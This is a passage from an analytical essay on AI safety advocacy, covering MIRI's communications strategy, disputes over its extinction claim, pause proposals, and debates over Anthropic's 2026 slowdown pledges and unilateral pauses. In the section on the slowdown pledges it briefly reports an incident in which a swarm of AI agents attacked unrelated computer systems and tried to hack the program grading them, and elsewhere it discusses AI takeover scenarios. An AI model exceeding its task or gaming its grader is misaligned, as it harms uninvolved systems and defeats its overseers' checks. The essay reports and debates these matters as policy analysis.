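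Kokotajlo is right that a danger doesn't become smaller because nobody can test for it in advance, but Barnett's complaint still matters for a communications strategy. MIRI asks policymakers to take drastic action based on its confidence, and a record of successful predictions is one of the few things that would let a non-specialist judge whether that confidence is deserved.

Better predictions might not have persuaded Barnett, because he also disagreed with MIRI about what a pause would do. He expected AI to bring large benefits to people alive today, including far fewer deaths. He thought a global pause would barely reduce the risk and might increase it, because whoever enforced it would need so much power. In November 2025 he and two co-authors renewed the charge of unfalsifiability in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025).

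### Is "kill everyone" candid?

Other readers questioned whether MIRI's central claim was as candid as MIRI professed to be. One, who works full time on reducing AI risk, agreed that an AI takeover would be terrible but doubted that it would kill literally everyone. The reader argued that an AI might care very slightly about humans or have reasons to bargain, and that keeping people alive would take almost no resources. The reader estimated that if misaligned AI took full control, there would be a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 50 per cent chance that more than a billion people would die or suffer something as bad. The reader asked MIRI either to defend the stronger claim properly or to say something like "high fractions of humanity".

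Duleba thought it implausible that an AI pursuing almost any goal would keep humans alive. She rejected "AIs might violently takeover the world" as an alternative because it reminded her of the Terminator films, in which plucky humans fight back, and she wanted to convey a total loss of control. She added that explaining the more exotic scenarios didn't seem a useful way to spend "weirdness points". A critic noticed a tension between this and the strategy, in which she had rejected advice to hoard credibility and never spend it on being weird.

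The critic was right that MIRI considers how an audience will react when it decides what to leave out, although leaving out a scenario you find very unlikely is much less serious than hiding your main conclusion. Another defender of the message said they wouldn't use such confident language if they thought humanity had even a 10 per cent chance of getting a small future of its own. They suspected some people at MIRI were significantly less pessimistic and wouldn't use it either. So the sentence can be candid coming from Duleba or Yudkowsky but too strong for some of their colleagues.

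### What would a shutdown involve?

One reader asked which policy MIRI was aiming for. A typical pause would forbid any training run larger than the largest so far. But developers also improve their algorithms, mostly through small test runs that this rule would allow, and these improvements advance at least as fast as computing power grows. The reader estimated that a full pause of this kind would less than double the time available, and asked what MIRI hoped to do with the extra time.

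Duleba made three points in MIRI's discussion of the strategy. The first was that rules can have loopholes, so policymakers need to understand the problem in order to adapt the rules as circumstances change. The second was that MIRI regarded its proposals as "an incredible longshot". The third was that even a little extra time might allow scientists to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could work on alignment.

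A reader objected that the strategy itself should have said it was unlikely to succeed, because a plan that will probably fail looks very different from one that should achieve at least part of its aim. Duleba wrote, "For clarity: we mostly just expect to die," and conceded that she could have repeated the odds in the strategy, though the January update had stated them clearly.

Another reader said closing the loophole might require shutting every AI lab, paying AI experts to leave their jobs, and making it illegal to teach or even discuss machine learning. The reader who had asked the original question found this useful as a first pass, after which people could look for more palatable ways to achieve the same thing. MIRI never endorsed the proposal, but it confirmed that it wants to shut down this research everywhere, including in governments and militaries, which goes much further than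 the regulation then under discussion.

### Can anyone steer the Overton window?

A broader objection to choosing words to move the Overton window is that doing it reliably requires predicting how listeners will react, and then how opponents, journalists and institutions will react to those reactions. Activists who took up "Defund the Police" in 2020 hoped that an extreme demand would make moderate reforms look reasonable. Instead, Republicans attached the slogan to Democrats who had never supported it, and the moderate reforms suffered by association.

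The objection applies to the cautious advocates at least as much as to MIRI, because they also rely on a forecast, that saying less now will let them say more later. For years many people who feared extinction from AI spoke publicly about milder risks, and then ChatGPT changed the conversation independently of their efforts. Bourgon himself credits ChatGPT with shifting the Overton window.

But Duleba also forecasts that blunt speech will get people's attention and that only the full message will produce a shutdown. She offers little evidence for either claim, and her case for candour is stronger without these forecasts. People who say what they think find out which of their arguments fail, and their allies know what they are agreeing to.

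### What MIRI did with the strategy

MIRI began 2024 with two people working on communications and hired three more by the end of April. One was Mitchell Howe, who describes in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* how he had left teaching after nineteen years and was still struggling to find his voice. In 2025 Howe wrote the team's review of the year, *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. MIRI had revived its newsletter, and Yudkowsky had appeared on PBS. The new website missed its planned launch dates and went live in early 2025, and the media asked for fewer interviews than in 2023. Some of the team were disappointed by how little it had published.

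Part of the trouble was that MIRI's staff disagreed about the audience, though they agreed about the danger. Senior staff knew the many ways clever technical people misunderstand the argument, while the new writers had experience explaining difficult ideas to ordinary people. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work, and by spring Duleba had concluded that this was a major obstacle to publishing anything. In a comment on a forum post by Roko, another member of the communications team gave the more routine explanation that much of the year had gone into the change of direction.

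Duleba had told LessWrong readers she hoped 2024 would bring faster output, growing use of the new website and, probably most important, reports from allies that MIRI's materials had helped them in policy conversations. Howe mentions no such reports and no measured change in anyone's opinion. The team's early message testing had produced only hypotheses. Howe expected MIRI to err in 2025 on the side of publishing sooner and accepting some awkwardness.

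In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the strategy's best-known product. Duleba had listed a short book for general readers among her projects, and this one became a New York Times bestseller. It reached far more people than anything the team published in 2024, and its cover carried the claim that LessWrong readers had disputed. Sales figures don't show how many readers it persuaded, or whether any of them were legislators.

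## Whether crediting partial steps helps

Soares could rank Anthropic first and still give it an F. Whether announcing the ranking helps depends on how companies respond to praise. On the optimistic view, public comparison helps the better company attract staff, customers and good press, and its rivals then copy what it did to earn them. Amodei has built Anthropic's strategy around this idea, which he calls the "race to the top".

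### How credit is supposed to work

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes three ways one careful company could improve the others. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors have to match those practices. Its published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of a particular practice, which he calls X. When candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

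This is weak evidence, since Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a rival can become interested in X without adopting it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, likes the dynamic but points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite X whether or not they care about it. The rival may therefore overestimate how much X matters to recruits.

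RSPs are easier to check. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei presented Anthropic's first RSP as an example for others to follow, and the other five companies later published similar policies. But governments were also asking for them, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain why the companies published them. Copying can also lower standards, as GovAI feared it would after Anthropic weakened its RSP.

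In Amodei's account, the credit comes from recruits rather than safety advocates, but recruits still have to learn from somebody which company is better. Six F grades would not help them choose between two job offers, but Soares's ranking might. MIRI wants the work to stop, so it would presumably prefer that they take neither job.

### Rivals copy the pace too

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic's "top" is "still woefully inadequate", so a rival that matches it is still doing something far too dangerous. Meanwhile, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can have this influence, which leads its rivals to race too.

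Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for the leading company but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can still get others to improve, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz counters that Anthropic could therefore exert its good influence from second place. Neither of them estimates how much influence Anthropic would lose by not leading.

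Even a practice that every company copies might not be worth the race that spread it. Suppose the practice cuts the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, but the race leaves the world with two fewer years for alignment research. The trade is worthwhile only if those two years would have cut the chance by less than a tenth. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, so he has reason to expect a lot from good practices. Soares has reason to expect very little from them, because he thinks current methods can't scale safely to superintelligence at all.

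Amodei also defends Anthropic's record, writing that it has often sacrificed revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice. Anyone who wants to reward good conduct has to tell these cases apart, because a step a company had to take is little evidence of what it will do next.

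### The slowdown pledges of 2026

In late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a given level of capability arrive.

On 9 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on training models there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly." Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, reproduces his post and a reply from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Hubinger agreed about the danger and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Coxon gave the companies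 no credit, while Hubinger, like Soares in 2023, gave some along with a grim overall verdict.

Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress for two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He thinks this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

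He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk, but he wanted companies to slow down rather than halt. He committed Anthropic to outside evaluators and proposed that companies in democracies agree on limits with help from their governments. Those governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states.

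By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). Agreeing with an essay requires little of a company, so this may not be the race to the top it looks like. Going by the timing, the executives could instead have been responding to their employees' letter and to Coxon's very public condemnation, so blame may have influenced them at least as much as praise.

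Amodei announced a more concrete step on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also try out waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

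### Six weeks or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day with Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, which commends Amodei for publishing his thoughts and calls the essay a step in the right direction, but "not far enough". In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate.

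The delay shrinks this much because Anthropic is postponing one training run while its research continues. When the run begins in January, Anthropic can presumably use whatever its researchers have learned in the meantime. A LessWrong reader found the same loophole in 2024 in proposals to cap the size of training runs.

Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect than the six-week delay. If Anthropic kept it up for the whole period in which AI is rapidly improving AI, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay these milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. All these figures are very uncertain, and those for the legal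 requirement rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. But if the estimates are even roughly right, giving credit according to how long each measure sounds would favor the less effective one.

Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things. Six weeks is a large part of a commercial lead that lasts only a few months, so the delay is evidence that Anthropic will give up some of that lead for safety, but it is a small part of the time Lifland thinks the world needs. The group's figure also doesn't count any benefit from better security or alignment, which were the stated purpose of the delay. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) thought Anthropic deserved credit for the whole package, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment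 and safety.

Lifland's response, like Soares's 2023 verdict, recognises that a step is better than nothing but says it is not enough. Soares compared companies, whereas Lifland compares measures and estimates how much each helps. Lifland's approach is more useful to a company, which learns that a longer waiting period would gain more time than another late training run. It also largely avoids the objection that ranking companies is a distraction.

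Lifland also says what would be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

Olle Häggström refused to give even this much credit. In September he had compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50, when the only safe thing to do is stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that he should have said 85 instead of 50, and that the 14-day wait nearly leaves him speechless. His analogy makes clear that he considers Anthropic's plan unsafe in absolute terms, but it would give Anthropic no reason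 to prefer a 90-day wait to a 14-day one, since neither is a full stop.

### What MIRI said about the companies

MIRI still says that a complete stop until someone solves the alignment problem is "the only reasonable response," so a pledge to slow down could not have satisfied MIRI.

On 16 September, four days after Amodei's first essay, MIRI's Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the anniversary of their book with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They criticise OpenAI's account of its escaped agents, writing that the company came only "kinda-sorta clean" at the end of July and that the public learned in August that things were much worse than its first announcements had implied. They are more neutral about Anthropic. They write that it stumbled upon the hacking ability of a nation state in its model Mythos, then launched Project Glasswing to try to prevent a cybersecurity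 crisis. The post came out almost eleven weeks before Anthropic announced its training delay, so it can't show what they thought of the delay.

Aaron Scher then wrote a statement for MIRI's blog, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. It opens with MIRI's two decades of warnings about extinction, a danger that Scher writes the policy world has only recently learned of. In its newsletter, MIRI did acknowledge the September pledges, writing that the global conversation on AI had begun in the wake of Coxon's resignation, the incidents with rogue AI, and "calls by AI CEOs" and over a thousand employees for a potential slowdown. MIRI was recognising that the executives helped to get the public's attention, not crediting their proposals.

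MIRI's November advertising campaign is aimed at people who may know nothing about the subject, and it treats the companies as a group. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) quotes MIRI's chief executive as saying that "AI companies are racing to build superintelligence" and that the public never agreed to the risks.

Soares went further that month by signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Future of Life Institute publicised on 18 November in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it weakens its pledges and races to build the technology it warns about. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Soares gave his title as MIRI's president but signed as an individual.

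The statement is compatible with his 2023 ranking but includes no such ranking itself. The signatories say that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and that they single out Anthropic because it is the only one that presents itself as a safety company. A reader who misses this explanation could easily conclude that Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI or Meta.

The statement also bears on the race to the top. If the company that talks most about safety attracts the most condemnation, its rivals may learn to talk about safety less. Such condemnation would discourage the lip service that Soares gave some credit for in 2023. On the other hand, Anthropic's reputation attracts recruits and investors, and if nobody challenges that reputation, a company can get these benefits without doing the work. Critics would do the most good by telling Anthropic which pledge to restore.

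### How hard to press the most careful company

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks some of this pressure is dangerous. His post "Against SURA" argues against the idea that the only ethical course is to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", with no plan for what happens if everyone else keeps racing. As he describes it, SURA requires safety-minded companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do, safety-minded employees to quit even if they work on alignment, and safety-minded countries to restrict AI alone.

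Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reconstructs Alexander's argument that a global pause, which Alexander calls Plan A, is the best outcome and worth trying for, but probably won't happen. Many of the futures in which humanity survives therefore depend on Plan C, in which there is no global pause. In Plan C, as Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies that take alignment seriously widen their lead as much as they can. When AI is about to become really dangerous, they agree on a pause among themselves and use their lead to make one system as safe as possible. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. If the careful companies stop now, they will have no lead to use.

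The economics writer Nicholas Decker agrees. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), he argues that precautions are costly and that a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. (Mechanize, which was hiring software engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) He also thinks AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years, which makes continuing to race look much less reckless.

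Mowshowitz concedes that Alexander is right not to count on a global pause and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks Alexander exaggerates the conflict between the two plans, since many of the same actions help both. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, though he is unsure. He also thinks people who quit the major labs and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. Coxon's post, with 170 million views, is good evidence that a resignation can get attention, but weaker evidence that attention leads to a pause.

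Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the principle behind Plan C. He thinks it amounts to saying that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good guys, and that we should therefore build it first. Any company or country that trusts itself can reason the same way, and if they all do, they will all race to build it. Alexander replied that he had favoured bargaining all along. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him repeating that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to arrange their pause.

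In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that a leading company stop its frontier training runs, or all its capabilities research, on terms it defines. It would move staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and it would resume training if the pause didn't lead others to pause. The company would therefore risk only part of its lead.

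Irving also denies that it is always easier to get a company to promise a conditional pause than to get it to pause. For example, a company might promise to stop when its main rival does. The rival might then announce that it has stopped while its data centres still run at full capacity, which could mean it is serving customers or training a new model. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rival's intentions, which Irving says companies tend not to do.

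None of these arguments is mainly about praise, so their implications for praise and blame are inferences. If Alexander is right, it matters a lot which company leads, and advocates should say which one is most careful so that it can attract good people, and be wary of campaigns that drive those people away. But they would also need to know whether the company will give up its lead when the time comes, and a six-week delay is a small, early test of that. If the supporters of SURA are right, praise does harm whenever it persuades a worried employee to stay.

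Irving's proposal allows both. A company that paused, invited its rivals to join and resumed when they refused would deserve credit for trying. Anthropic's delay falls short of this because, as Amodei describes it, its length doesn't depend on what any rival does. Irving also signed the statement against Anthropic, so he evidently sees no conflict between condemning a company and telling it how to do better.

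The value of Plan C also depends on how long alignment takes. If a few months of concentrated work is enough, a careful company's lead could save everyone, and undermining that company would be a serious mistake. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. If he is right, no company has a lead worth protecting, and crediting Anthropic for its six weeks is useful mainly if it makes governments more willing to impose a much longer delay on everyone.
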